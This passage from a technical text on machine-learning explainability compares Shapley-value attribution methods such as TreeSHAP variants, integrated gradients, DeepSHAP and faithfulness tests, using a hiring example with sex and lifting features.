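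Interventional TreeSHAP does this for the marginal game. Consider one reference input $r$ and one leaf with score $c$. A composite input reaches the leaf only if it passes every test on the path. Let $A$ contain the features that pass their tests with the value in $x$ but not with the value in $r$, and let $B$ contain those that pass with the value in $r$ but not with the value in $x$. (If a feature fails with both values, no composite input reaches the leaf.) The composite input reaches the leaf exactly when all of $A$ is present and all of $B$ is absent. With $a$ and $b$ for the sizes of the two sets, the leaf contributes

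$$\phi_i = c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad \phi_j = -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \text{ for } j \in B.$$

The fraction for $i$ is the probability that, in a random order, all the features in $A$ come before all those in $B$ and $i$ is the last feature in $A$. The fraction for $j$ is the probability that all the features in $A$ come before all those in $B$ and $j$ is the first feature in $B$.

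For $f_{both}$ at $(1,1)$, only the leaf with score 1 matters. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, both features are in $A$ and get 1/2 each. With $(1,0)$ as the reference, only "good lifter" is in $A$, so it gets 1. Averaging over the company's applicants gives 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter", which are the exact values for the marginal game.

Chen and colleagues single this algorithm out because it has neither bias nor variance for a nontrivial model. This is true for a given reference sample, but the sample can be too small. The running time is proportional to the number of references, which encourages analysts to use few. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 references and that the experiments in the paper that introduced the algorithm used 200. *From Decision Trees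 to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the SHAP package limits the sample to 100. A sample of that size would be far too small for some features of the bicycle model.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

The original version of TreeSHAP doesn't need a reference sample. If a tree tests a feature that is present, the algorithm follows the branch for the value in the explained input. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the shares of the training data that went each way. Writing $T_x$ for the branch that $x$ takes, $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the two branches and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for their shares,

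$$v_T(S) = \begin{cases} v_{T_x}(S) & \text{if the tested feature is in } S, \\ p_1\, v_{T_1}(S) + p_2\, v_{T_2}(S) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At a leaf, the payoff is the leaf's score. Lundberg and his co-authors intended this to approximate the conditional game, but it is a distinct game that depends on how the tree is arranged.

The company can build $f_{both}$ as a tree in two ways. One tree tests sex first and then, for men, lifting. The other tests lifting first and then, for good lifters, sex. They give every applicant the same score. These are the payoffs at $(1,1)$:

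| Features present | Path-dependent, sex first | Path-dependent, lifting first | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| male | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| good lifter | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| male, good lifter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to male** | 0.078 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| **Attribution to good lifter** | 0.422 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.472 |

In each tree, one single-feature payoff matches the conditional game and the other matches the marginal game, because a present feature changes the weights only for tests further down the tree. When sex is tested first, knowing that the applicant is a man makes the algorithm use the share of good lifters among men, 0.556. But knowing that he lifts well doesn't affect the test of sex, which still uses the overall share of 0.9. This tree happens to give the same attributions as the causal game in which sex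 influences lifting, although the algorithm has no information about causes.

With these data, a learning algorithm wouldn't normally produce the tree that tests lifting first, because its branch for women who lift well receives no applicants. Suppose instead that 1% of applicants are women who lift well and 9% are women who don't. The tree that tests sex first still gives 0.078 and 0.422, while the tree that tests lifting first gives 0.015 and 0.485. The marginal game gives 0.055 and 0.445, and the conditional game gives 0.038 and 0.462. The four results still differ, so the empty branch didn't cause the disagreement.

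The tree that tests sex first doesn't record how many women lift well, so its counts can't give the share of good lifters among all applicants, which the marginal game requires. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg what the method assumes about the features, he replied that they follow "the distribution generated by the tree". If the features are independent in the training data, the path-dependent game is the same as the marginal one.

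Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives zero to any feature that the tree never tests, but it can credit a feature whose tests don't affect the score. If a tree for $f_{male}$ tests only sex, "male" gets 0.1 and "good lifter" gets 0. If the tree first tests lifting and then sex on both branches, the scores are the same, but each feature gets 0.05. Such redundant tests are plausible in a random forest, which often considers only a random subset of features for each test.

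Filom and colleagues constructed an example in which the arrangement of the tree reverses the ranking of the features. Their model outputs 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. Otherwise, it outputs 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. For inputs with a negative $x_1$ and a positive $x_2$, which make up 27% of the data, their figures imply these attributions:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
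| Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The two trees are almost equally good by the criteria that learning algorithms use to choose the first test, so a small change in the training data could determine which one is learned. More data wouldn't make the path-dependent attributions agree. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this reversal, so the example doesn't show how often it happens with real models.

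### Finding out which variant the software used

A chart labelled "TreeSHAP" could show either variant. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) says that TreeSHAP typically computes the marginal game. By contrast, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), which proposes a faster algorithm for the path-dependent variant, says that this variant is the most widely used in practice because it is efficient.

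Software packages also differ in which variant they use. In 2023, Filom and colleagues reported that the SHAP package used the interventional variant by default. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* notes that XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, has the path-dependent variant built in. Two analysts using the default settings can therefore get different attributions from the same trained model. In the SHAP package, the `feature_perturbation` setting selects the variant. Setting it explicitly is safer than relying on the default, which may change between versions. If a report mentions no reference sample, its TreeSHAP values are probably path-dependent.

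Newer algorithms make the interventional variant faster to compute, which weakens the main argument for the path-dependent one. The Woodelf algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* computes both. It represents the trees as a weighted sum of conditions that require some features to be present and others to be absent, as in the leaf calculation for interventional TreeSHAP. References that pass the same tests on a path have the same effect there, so Woodelf can count them together instead of processing every pair of explained input and reference. Its running time therefore depends on the number of inputs and the number of references separately, rather than on their product, which is 100 million for 10,000 of each. According to *Woodelf++* (2026), the path-dependent variant requires only a slight change to the weighted conditions. The drawback is that the running time includes a term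 that grows as $3^D$ with the depth $D$ of the trees. This is 729 for a depth of 6 but over 14 million for a depth of 15.

Filom and colleagues avoid using a reference sample for CatBoost, a library whose trees apply the same test at every node of a level. The leaves of such a tree form a complete grid, so the stored training counts give all the proportions needed to compute the marginal game. The algorithm calculates the attributions for every leaf in advance and then looks them up. The result is exact when the reference sample is the whole training set.

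### Integrated gradients

Tree algorithms don't work for neural networks, but a neural network has gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each feature. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up these responses along the straight line from the reference input to the explained input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

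Like Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients uses a single reference, and its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, but the two methods can divide this total differently. Suppose the company extends $f_{both}$ to fractional values with $f = x_1 x_2^2$, where $x_1$ is "male" and $x_2$ is "good lifter", which leaves every real applicant's score unchanged. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, so integrated gradients gives 1/3 to "male" and 2/3 to "good lifter", whereas Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each.

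Both methods generalise the Shapley value to features with many possible values. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to share costs. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. In the example, the Shapley values of the steps of "male" add up to $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}$:

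| Steps per feature | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The Shapley value is also an integral. In a formula that Chen and colleagues describe,

$$\phi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[v(G_q \cup \{i\}) - v(G_q)\right] dq,$$

where $G_q$ is a random coalition that includes each of the other features with probability $q$. With Baseline Shapley, every feature is therefore at either its explained value or its reference value, and the formula averages the outputs for these mixtures. Integrated gradients instead uses blended inputs, in which every feature has moved the same fraction of the way. The two methods agree if the model is linear in each feature while the others stay fixed, as in the extension $x_1 x_2$. In general, integrated gradients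 depends on the model's behaviour between the real values. For binary features such as sex, the company's data say nothing about that behaviour.

For images, blending the input with the reference can be an advantage. If the reference is a black image, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the picture, while Baseline Shapley uses images that combine black pixels with original ones. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these combined images less realistic.

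Sundararajan and Najmi also show that replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality in the uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley gives integrated gradients instead. Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the reference is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the same point, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$, while Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley here, but these figures don't follow from their definition.) They don't think either method's answer is clearly better.

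Software approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line. With five evenly spaced points (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), the attributions for $x_1 x_2^2$ are 0.33 and 0.66, which add up to 0.99 instead of 1. Checking the total can therefore detect numerical error here, unlike with KernelSHAP, although errors in different features can cancel out.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over references drawn from a distribution, just as the marginal game averages over single-reference games. A sampling procedure often called GradientSHAP estimates it by repeatedly drawing a random reference and a random point on the line between it and the explained input.

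For $x_1 x_2^2$, with the company's applicants as references, expected gradients gives 0.033 to "male" and 0.467 to "good lifter". The Shapley values of the marginal game are 0.05 and 0.45. Taking more samples brings the estimates closer to 0.033 and 0.467, not to the Shapley values. With the extension $x_1 x_2$, the two methods agree. A chart labelled "GradientSHAP" therefore shows the Shapley values of the marginal game only for certain models.

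### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT runs a neural network on the input being explained and on one reference, then passes the difference in output back through the layers to the features. Under its Rescale rule, each unit's multiplier is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these multipliers along the connections to get the attributions.

Suppose the company's network has a single unit that outputs the larger of 0 and $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$. It scores each of the four kinds of applicant as $f_{both}$ does. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the unit's input rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and its output rises by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. "Male" contributes 1 to the rise in the input and "good lifter" contributes 2, so they get 1/3 and 2/3, whereas Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each.

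The Rescale rule and integrated gradients agree in this case. Sarpong and Commey write that the two methods also converge in general as the changes in the input become small. But with larger networks, DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how the network arranges a calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this problem with layer-by-layer methods, using the product of three features that are each 1 in the explained input and 0 in the reference. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then the result by $x_3$, a layer-by-layer Shapley calculation gives 1/2 to $x_3$ and 1/4 to each of the others. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets the 1/2. Applying Baseline Shapley to the whole model gives each feature 1/3 in both cases.

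DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over a sample of references. Chen and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as a biased estimate of Baseline Shapley and DeepSHAP as a biased estimate of the marginal values. For the single-unit network, DeepSHAP gives 0.033 and 0.467 with the company's applicants as references, and using more references wouldn't change this. Rerunning it wouldn't reveal the bias, because the calculation is deterministic once the references are fixed. An analyst can measure the bias for a few predictions by comparing the results with accurate KernelSHAP estimates for the same references.

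DeepSHAP is still useful for large networks because the computation it needs is only about proportional to the size of the network times the number of references. Two other methods reduce the bias but have other drawbacks. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) had a lower bias than DeepLIFT in an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, but with $d$ features it can need on the order of $d^2$ model evaluations. Shapley Explanation Networks restrict each unit to a few inputs. Their Baseline Shapley values are exact when there is a single hidden layer, but these networks predict less accurately than other deep models.

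### When exact computation is feasible

Researchers in complexity theory ask whether an algorithm can run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Here the size depends on the model, the data distribution and the number of features. If a problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found one. Marzouk and colleagues compared several games and models:

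| Model | Single-reference game | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, decision tree, or sum of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial if features are independent, NP-hard for a data sample |
| Majority vote of trees | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can't be a general method for the conditional game because it runs in polynomial time, and computing the conditional values exactly for a tree and a data sample is NP-hard (first row). For the other two games, Marzouk and colleagues show that the values can also be computed in polynomial time when the reference distribution is a hidden Markov model, a family that includes data samples and independent features as special cases.

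Explaining one tree at a time works only for a sum or an average of trees, and a majority vote is neither. Marzouk and colleagues prove that a majority vote is hard to explain even with a single reference. They build one tree for each of the $m$ clauses of a logical formula. Each tree votes yes if its clause is true and an extra feature equals 1. They then add $m-1$ trees that always vote no, so the majority is yes only if all the clauses are true. If the explained input contains only ones and the reference only zeros, the composite inputs cover every true/false assignment of the formula's variables. The extra feature therefore gets a positive attribution exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete.

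This result affects which model output to explain. In a boosted-tree classifier, the trees' outputs usually add up to the log-odds. TreeSHAP can therefore explain the log-odds exactly by adding the trees' attributions, but that sum doesn't explain the probability or the decision.

*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that a model's Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the simpler problem of computing its expected output can be solved in polynomial time. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the list of feasible models to certain tensor networks, which represent a function as a product of many small arrays. It also shows that exact values are feasible for neural networks with binary weights and activations if their width and the number of connections per unit are limited, even if they have many layers.

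NP-hardness describes how hard it is to compute exact values in the worst case as the problem grows. An analyst can still compute exact values for a neural network with few features, or estimate them for a larger one.

### The methods compared

Chen and colleagues recommend that every analysis report its treatment of absent features, references and estimation method. The table lists these for the methods covered so far, along with the output each can explain. "Dependence" means the replacement values depend on the features that are present.

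| Method | Output | Reference | Dependence | Value | Exact or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | Any | One chosen input | No | Shapley | Exact if all coalitions are feasible |
| IME | Any | Uniform or another distribution with independent features | No | Shapley | Estimated from random orders |
| QII, averaged | Any, including group rates | Random draws from the data | No | Shapley | Estimated from random samples |
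| KernelSHAP | Any | Sample of inputs | No, in the usual version | Shapley | Estimated by regression, exact with all coalitions |
| Conditional methods | Any | Data distribution | Yes, through correlations | Shapley | Payoffs estimated too |
| Causal Shapley values | Any | Data distribution and causal graph | Yes, through causal effects | Shapley | Payoffs estimated too |
| LinearSHAP | Weighted sum of features | Average of the sample | No | Shapley | Exact |
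| Interventional TreeSHAP | Sum or average of trees | Sample of inputs | No | Shapley | Exact for the sample |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Sum or average of trees | Training counts in the trees | Partly, through the order of tests | Shapley | Exact for its own game only |
| Integrated gradients | Any differentiable output | One chosen input | No | Aumann–Shapley | Numerical approximation |
| Expected gradients | Any differentiable output | Sample of inputs | No | Average of Aumann–Shapley values | Estimated from random samples |
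| DeepLIFT | Neural network output | One chosen input | No | Approximates Shapley | Not random, but biased |
| DeepSHAP | Neural network output | Sample of inputs | No | Approximates Shapley | Not random for a fixed sample, but biased |

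## Comparing explanations from different methods

Two analysts explain why $f_{both}$ gives the applicant $(1,1)$ a score of 1. One reports 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter", while the other reports 0.375 for each. Both analysts computed Shapley values exactly. To decide whether their explanations conflict, we need to know what they did differently.

Several papers propose general frameworks that include many attribution methods as special cases. These frameworks show what two methods have in common, but they can't resolve disagreements about anything they don't specify.

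### What the frameworks hold fixed

In Lundberg and Lee's framework, an explanation is a constant plus one number for each present feature. LIME and DeepLIFT explanations also have this form, so they can be plotted on the same kind of chart as Shapley values. But if two analysts use different rules for absent features, each computes the unique Shapley values of a different game.

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, any removal rule can be combined with any output and any summary. An analyst can therefore compare two methods by starting from one and changing a single choice at a time until reaching the other, even if the methods in between have no names. Integrated gradients falls outside the framework because it blends inputs instead of removing features.

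Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, include gradient methods by treating an explanation as a simple model $g$ that approximates $f$ around the explained input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to $x$, its distribution is the "neighbourhood", and $\ell$ measures the error. They show that eight methods fit this formula with a linear $g$ and differ only in the neighbourhood and $\ell$. KernelSHAP sets random groups of features to zero and uses squared error. Integrated gradients multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 and compares gradients.

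Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. The best explanation is therefore defined only for a chosen neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model when it is as simple as the explanation. For a linear model with continuous features, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, returns the coefficients $\beta_i$, while KernelSHAP and integrated gradients return $\beta_i x_i$. They therefore prefer SmoothGrad for continuous data. This makes sense for a user who wants to know how the score responds to a small change, but $\beta_i x_i$ is the right answer for a user who wants to know how much each feature contributed relative to an all-zeros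 reference. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 2 and a value of 3, SmoothGrad returns 2 and the other two methods return 6, and these results don't conflict.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, argue that Shapley values don't approximate a model locally, because they don't depend on how the model behaves near the explained input. Suppose a model selects job applicants who score at least 50 on a lifting test, and we compare an applicant who scored 60 with a reference who scored 20. The lifting score gets an attribution of 1, and it would still get 1 if the threshold were 21 or 59, so a Shapley value doesn't show the effect of a small change. KernelSHAP does fit a linear function, as Han and colleagues say, but it does so using composite inputs that can be far from the applicant.

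### Main effects and interactions

A functional decomposition gives a more detailed comparison of games. It writes the prediction as the base value, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each larger group of features. The effect of a group $S$ is

$$f_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

As in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation for IME, the Shapley value gives each feature its main effect and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

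$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S}{|S|}.$$

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that games and decompositions correspond one to one, provided that each coalition's payoff depends only on the values of its own features and the payoff of all features together is the prediction. Choosing a decomposition therefore means choosing a game, so the decomposition can't be independent evidence for that game over another.

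For $f_{both}$ at $(1,1)$, suppose the analyst draws references with independent features. A reference is male with probability $p_1$ and a good lifter with probability $p_2$. The payoffs are $p_1p_2$ with no features present, $p_2$ with "male", $p_1$ with "good lifter" and 1 with both. The effects are:

| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Male | $p_2(1-p_1)$ |
| Good lifter | $p_1(1-p_2)$ |
| Interaction | $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ |

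"Male" gets its main effect and half of the interaction:

$$\phi_{male} = p_2(1-p_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_1)(1-p_2) = \frac{(1-p_1)(1+p_2)}{2}.$$

Each effect is also the probability of one kind of reference. The main effect of "male" is the probability of a woman who lifts well, because changing her sex alone would raise her score to 1. The interaction is the probability of a reference with neither feature, who would need both changes. This interpretation still works in the marginal game if sex and lifting are correlated in the references, so we can read the effects directly from the reference distribution:

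| References | Base value | Main effect, male | Main effect, good lifter | Interaction | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1,0) only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.375) |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | (0.075, 0.475) |
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | (0.05, 0.45) |

Changing the reference moves credit between the main effects and the interaction, even though the model always combines the two features in the same way. The applicant's whole score is attributed to the interaction when the reference is somebody who has neither feature, but to the main effect of lifting when the reference is a man who lifts badly.

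When the reference features are independent, statisticians call the decomposition functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Each effect then averages to zero over the references, and the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the model's output. For $f_{both}$ under the product distribution, the variance is 0.2475, of which 0.2025 comes from lifting, 0.0225 from sex and 0.0225 from the interaction. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) connect SHAP to this literature and add that the applicants' real features may be correlated, as long as the analyst draws each replacement value separately. However, they see no obvious practical benefit yet. Researchers usually use functional ANOVA to study slow physical simulations with few inputs, whereas machine-learning models are fast to run and may have thousands of features.

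The attributions alone don't determine the decomposition. Suppose another model gives applicants half a point for being male and half a point for lifting well. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, its attributions at $(1,1)$ are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for $f_{both}$. But it gives a man who lifts badly a score of 0.5, while $f_{both}$ gives him 0.

Bordt and von Luxburg address this by reporting interactions among up to $n$ features, which they call $n$-Shapley values. With all applicants as references and $n = 2$, the attributions of 0.05 and 0.45 become main effects of 0 and 0.4 and an interaction of 0.1. Interactions among many features are harder to estimate. In a test with a checkerboard pattern, they estimated a three-feature interaction precisely and could reliably detect a seven-feature interaction, but estimating the latter precisely would have required prohibitively many samples. With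 too few samples, the estimates included effects for smaller groups of features that had none.

"Interaction" has a different meaning in the conditional game. For $f_{male}$ at $(1,1)$, each feature has a main effect of 0.1 and the interaction is −0.1, even though the model uses only sex. The interaction is negative because the features carry the same information, since lifting well already implies that the applicant is male. A conditional interaction is therefore not evidence that the model combines features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) derive the same effect for linear models with correlated features in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

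Their framework also classifies methods by how much of each interaction they credit to a feature. A "pure" effect is the change in payoff when the feature joins first, and a "full" effect is the change when it joins last. The Shapley value lies between them in this example, with all applicants as references:

| Effect | Male | Good lifter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
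| Full | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Unary QII for an individual's outcome is a full effect. Even the sign of a feature's credit can depend on which effect the analyst reports. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value, because it interacted positively with "bad" and "enjoyable".

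### Finding the source of a disagreement

If two explanations disagree, the analyst can compare them in this order:

1. **Output and features.** Check that both explain the same output for the same input and divide it among the same features.
2. **Base values.** If these differ, the games differ. If they are equal, the games may still differ.
3. **References.** Give both methods the same reference inputs.
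4. **Dependence rule.** Check whether the replacement values depend on the features that are present.
5. **Value.** Check whether both methods report the Shapley value, or whether one reports something else, such as a full effect or an integrated gradient.
6. **Estimator.** Increase the number of samples, or calculate both results exactly.

The analyst should change one thing at a time and recalculate after each change. The two explanations at the start have the same output and features but different base values. One analyst drew whole applicants from the company's data, which gave a base value of 0.5, while the other drew each feature uniformly, which gave 0.25. The attributions therefore sum to 0.5 in the first explanation and 0.75 in the second. Starting from the second, drawing each feature separately but with its frequency in the data changes the attributions from 0.375 each to 0.075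 for "male" and 0.475 for lifting. Drawing whole applicants then changes them to 0.05 and 0.45, which match the first explanation. The attributions for "male" differ by 0.325 in total, of which 0.3 comes from how common men and good lifters are in the data and 0.025 from the correlation between sex and lifting.

The order of the changes can affect how much of the gap each one accounts for. Suppose we compare the uniform result with the conditional one, in which "male" gets 0.028. If we switch to the company's data first, "male" falls to 0.05, and the change of dependence rule accounts for the remaining 0.022. If we change the dependence rule first, the attribution stays the same because the features are independent under the uniform distribution, so the change of data accounts for the whole gap. An analyst who reports the contribution of each change should therefore also report the order.

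If the documentation doesn't specify the game, the analyst can run the software on a model for which she knows the attributions each game gives. With the company's data and $f_{male}$ at $(1,1)$, the marginal game gives 0.1 and 0, the conditional game gives 0.05 for each feature, and uniform references give 0.5 and 0. If the result is 0.1 and 0, she can also run $f_{both}$, where "male" gets 0.05 if the software draws whole applicants and 0.075 if it draws the features separately.

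Sarpong and Commey suggest a shorter protocol. They would check the output and the features, compare the games and references, and measure the estimation error against a run with a larger budget. They would report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Two methods that both use the Shapley value cannot disagree in that case, so the remaining disagreements are between methods such as Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, which divide the same total by different rules.

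They also state as a principle that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". This is a good warning for anyone comparing charts from different software, but it isn't always true. For $f_{both}$, lifting gets 0.5 with $(0,0)$ as the reference and 1 with $(1,0)$. Both references have the same value for lifting, so a model without interactions would give lifting the same attribution in both cases. The difference therefore proves that $f_{both}$ has an interaction between lifting and sex, which neither explanation could prove alone.

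### Rescaling and ranking

Analysts sometimes convert attributions into percentages to make two charts look comparable. This is harmless if the models' outputs differ only by a constant factor, as when one model reports scores from 0 to 1 and another reports the same scores from 0 to 100. By linearity, the attributions then differ by the same factor.

Rescaling attributions to percentages is misleading if the base values differ. With $(0,0)$ as the reference, each feature gets 0.5 under $f_{both}$, and with uniform references each gets 0.375. After rescaling, each feature gets 50% in both cases, although the attributions explain gaps of 1 and 0.75. Rescaling also gives confusing results when attributions have opposite signs. In the lifting and driving example, attributions of 0.3 and −0.2 for a gap of 0.1 would become 300% and −200%.

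Ranks discard even more information. Lifting ranks first in the marginal attributions of $f_{both}$ (0.05 and 0.45), in its conditional attributions (0.028 and 0.472) and in the marginal attributions of $f_{lift}$ (0 and 0.5). An auditor who compared only the ranks could not distinguish a model that rejects every woman from one that ignores sex.

Comparing ranks can also exaggerate a disagreement. If a model has two features and both have a true Shapley value of 0.375, two accurate estimates could rank them in opposite orders because of tiny sampling errors. The rank correlation between the estimates would then be −1, the lowest possible value.

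### How much methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

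One reason the participants gave was that LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model, whereas SHAP values add up to the probability of the predicted class. SHAP values add up to that probability minus the base value. The objection doesn't apply to two Shapley explanations of the same output, because their values have the same units.

Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. For the Lending Club borrower, the debt-to-income ratio raised the predicted risk compared with one group of applicants and lowered it compared with another. However, one participant described two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy had opposite signs, and thought that only one of them was compatible with trusting the prediction.

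Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k},$$

where $T_k(A)$ contains the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in explanation $A$. Chance alone produces an average agreement of $k/d$, so two random rankings of ten features share half of their top five. A score of 0.5 is poor in that case but impressive if there are 100 features.

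Six explanation methods frequently disagreed when compared on four data sets using eight models. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation was below 0.5. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists answered questions about how to resolve a disagreement. In 86% of the answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

The comparison included gradients, LIME and SHAP, which measure different quantities. It therefore shows that users can't treat these methods as interchangeable, but not how much of the disagreement came from the game, the references or sampling error.

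Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used four normally distributed features with means of 0 and the function

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,$$

which ignores $x_4$. They fitted a model of the correct form and explained the input $(1,1,1,1)$ while varying the correlation between the features. When the features were uncorrelated, the different replacement rules agreed. For a correlation of 0.9, the formula implies these exact values for $x_1$ and $x_4$:

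| Replacement | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | (2.00, 0) | (2.83, 0) | (4.00, 0) |
| Marginal | (2.00, 0) | (2.38, 0) | (4.00, 0) |
| Conditional | (6.50, 6.37) | (1.81, 1.68) | (0.14, 0) |

In the conditional game, the ignored feature's pure effect is almost as large as $x_1$'s. Here, the choice of value matters as much as the replacement rule. An analyst who compared only full effects would conclude that the conditional game gives $x_1$ much less credit than the marginal game does, while the pure effects suggest the opposite.

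Two studies from 2026 each isolate one source of disagreement. One compared 11 estimators, including OddSHAP, that all estimated the same game. The other, by Olsen and Christensen, kept the predictions fixed and compared ways of calculating the payoffs. Neither study shows how often the methods compared by Krishna and colleagues would rank features differently.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could avoid confusing users, but two explanations can agree and still use the wrong references for the question. Agreement also doesn't show what the model does on other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about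 the model unless we assume the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

### Testing which explanation is more faithful

Researchers often try to settle disagreements between explanations with a faithfulness test. They replace some of the features, observe how the output changes and check which explanation better predicted the change. Like the attribution methods, the test needs a rule for replacing features, and it favours explanations computed with the same rule.

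The two explanations of $f_{both}$ show how this happens. Replace "male", "good lifter" or both, and compare the average drop in the score with the sum of the attributions for the replaced features. If the replacement values come from random applicants, the drops are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. If they come from the uniform distribution, the drops are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The sums of the squared errors are:

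| Replacement values in the test | Error of (0.05, 0.45) | Error of (0.375, 0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| Random applicants | 0.005 | 0.154 |
| Uniform | 0.268 | 0.031 |

Each explanation wins clearly when the test uses its own reference distribution. Nothing about the model or the attributions has changed between the rows.

Han and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained 100 of its predictions. They then changed the features that each method ranked least important, and counted a smaller change in the prediction as a better result. When they set these features to zero, KernelSHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and two related methods did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Other models and a data set of credit applications gave similar results.

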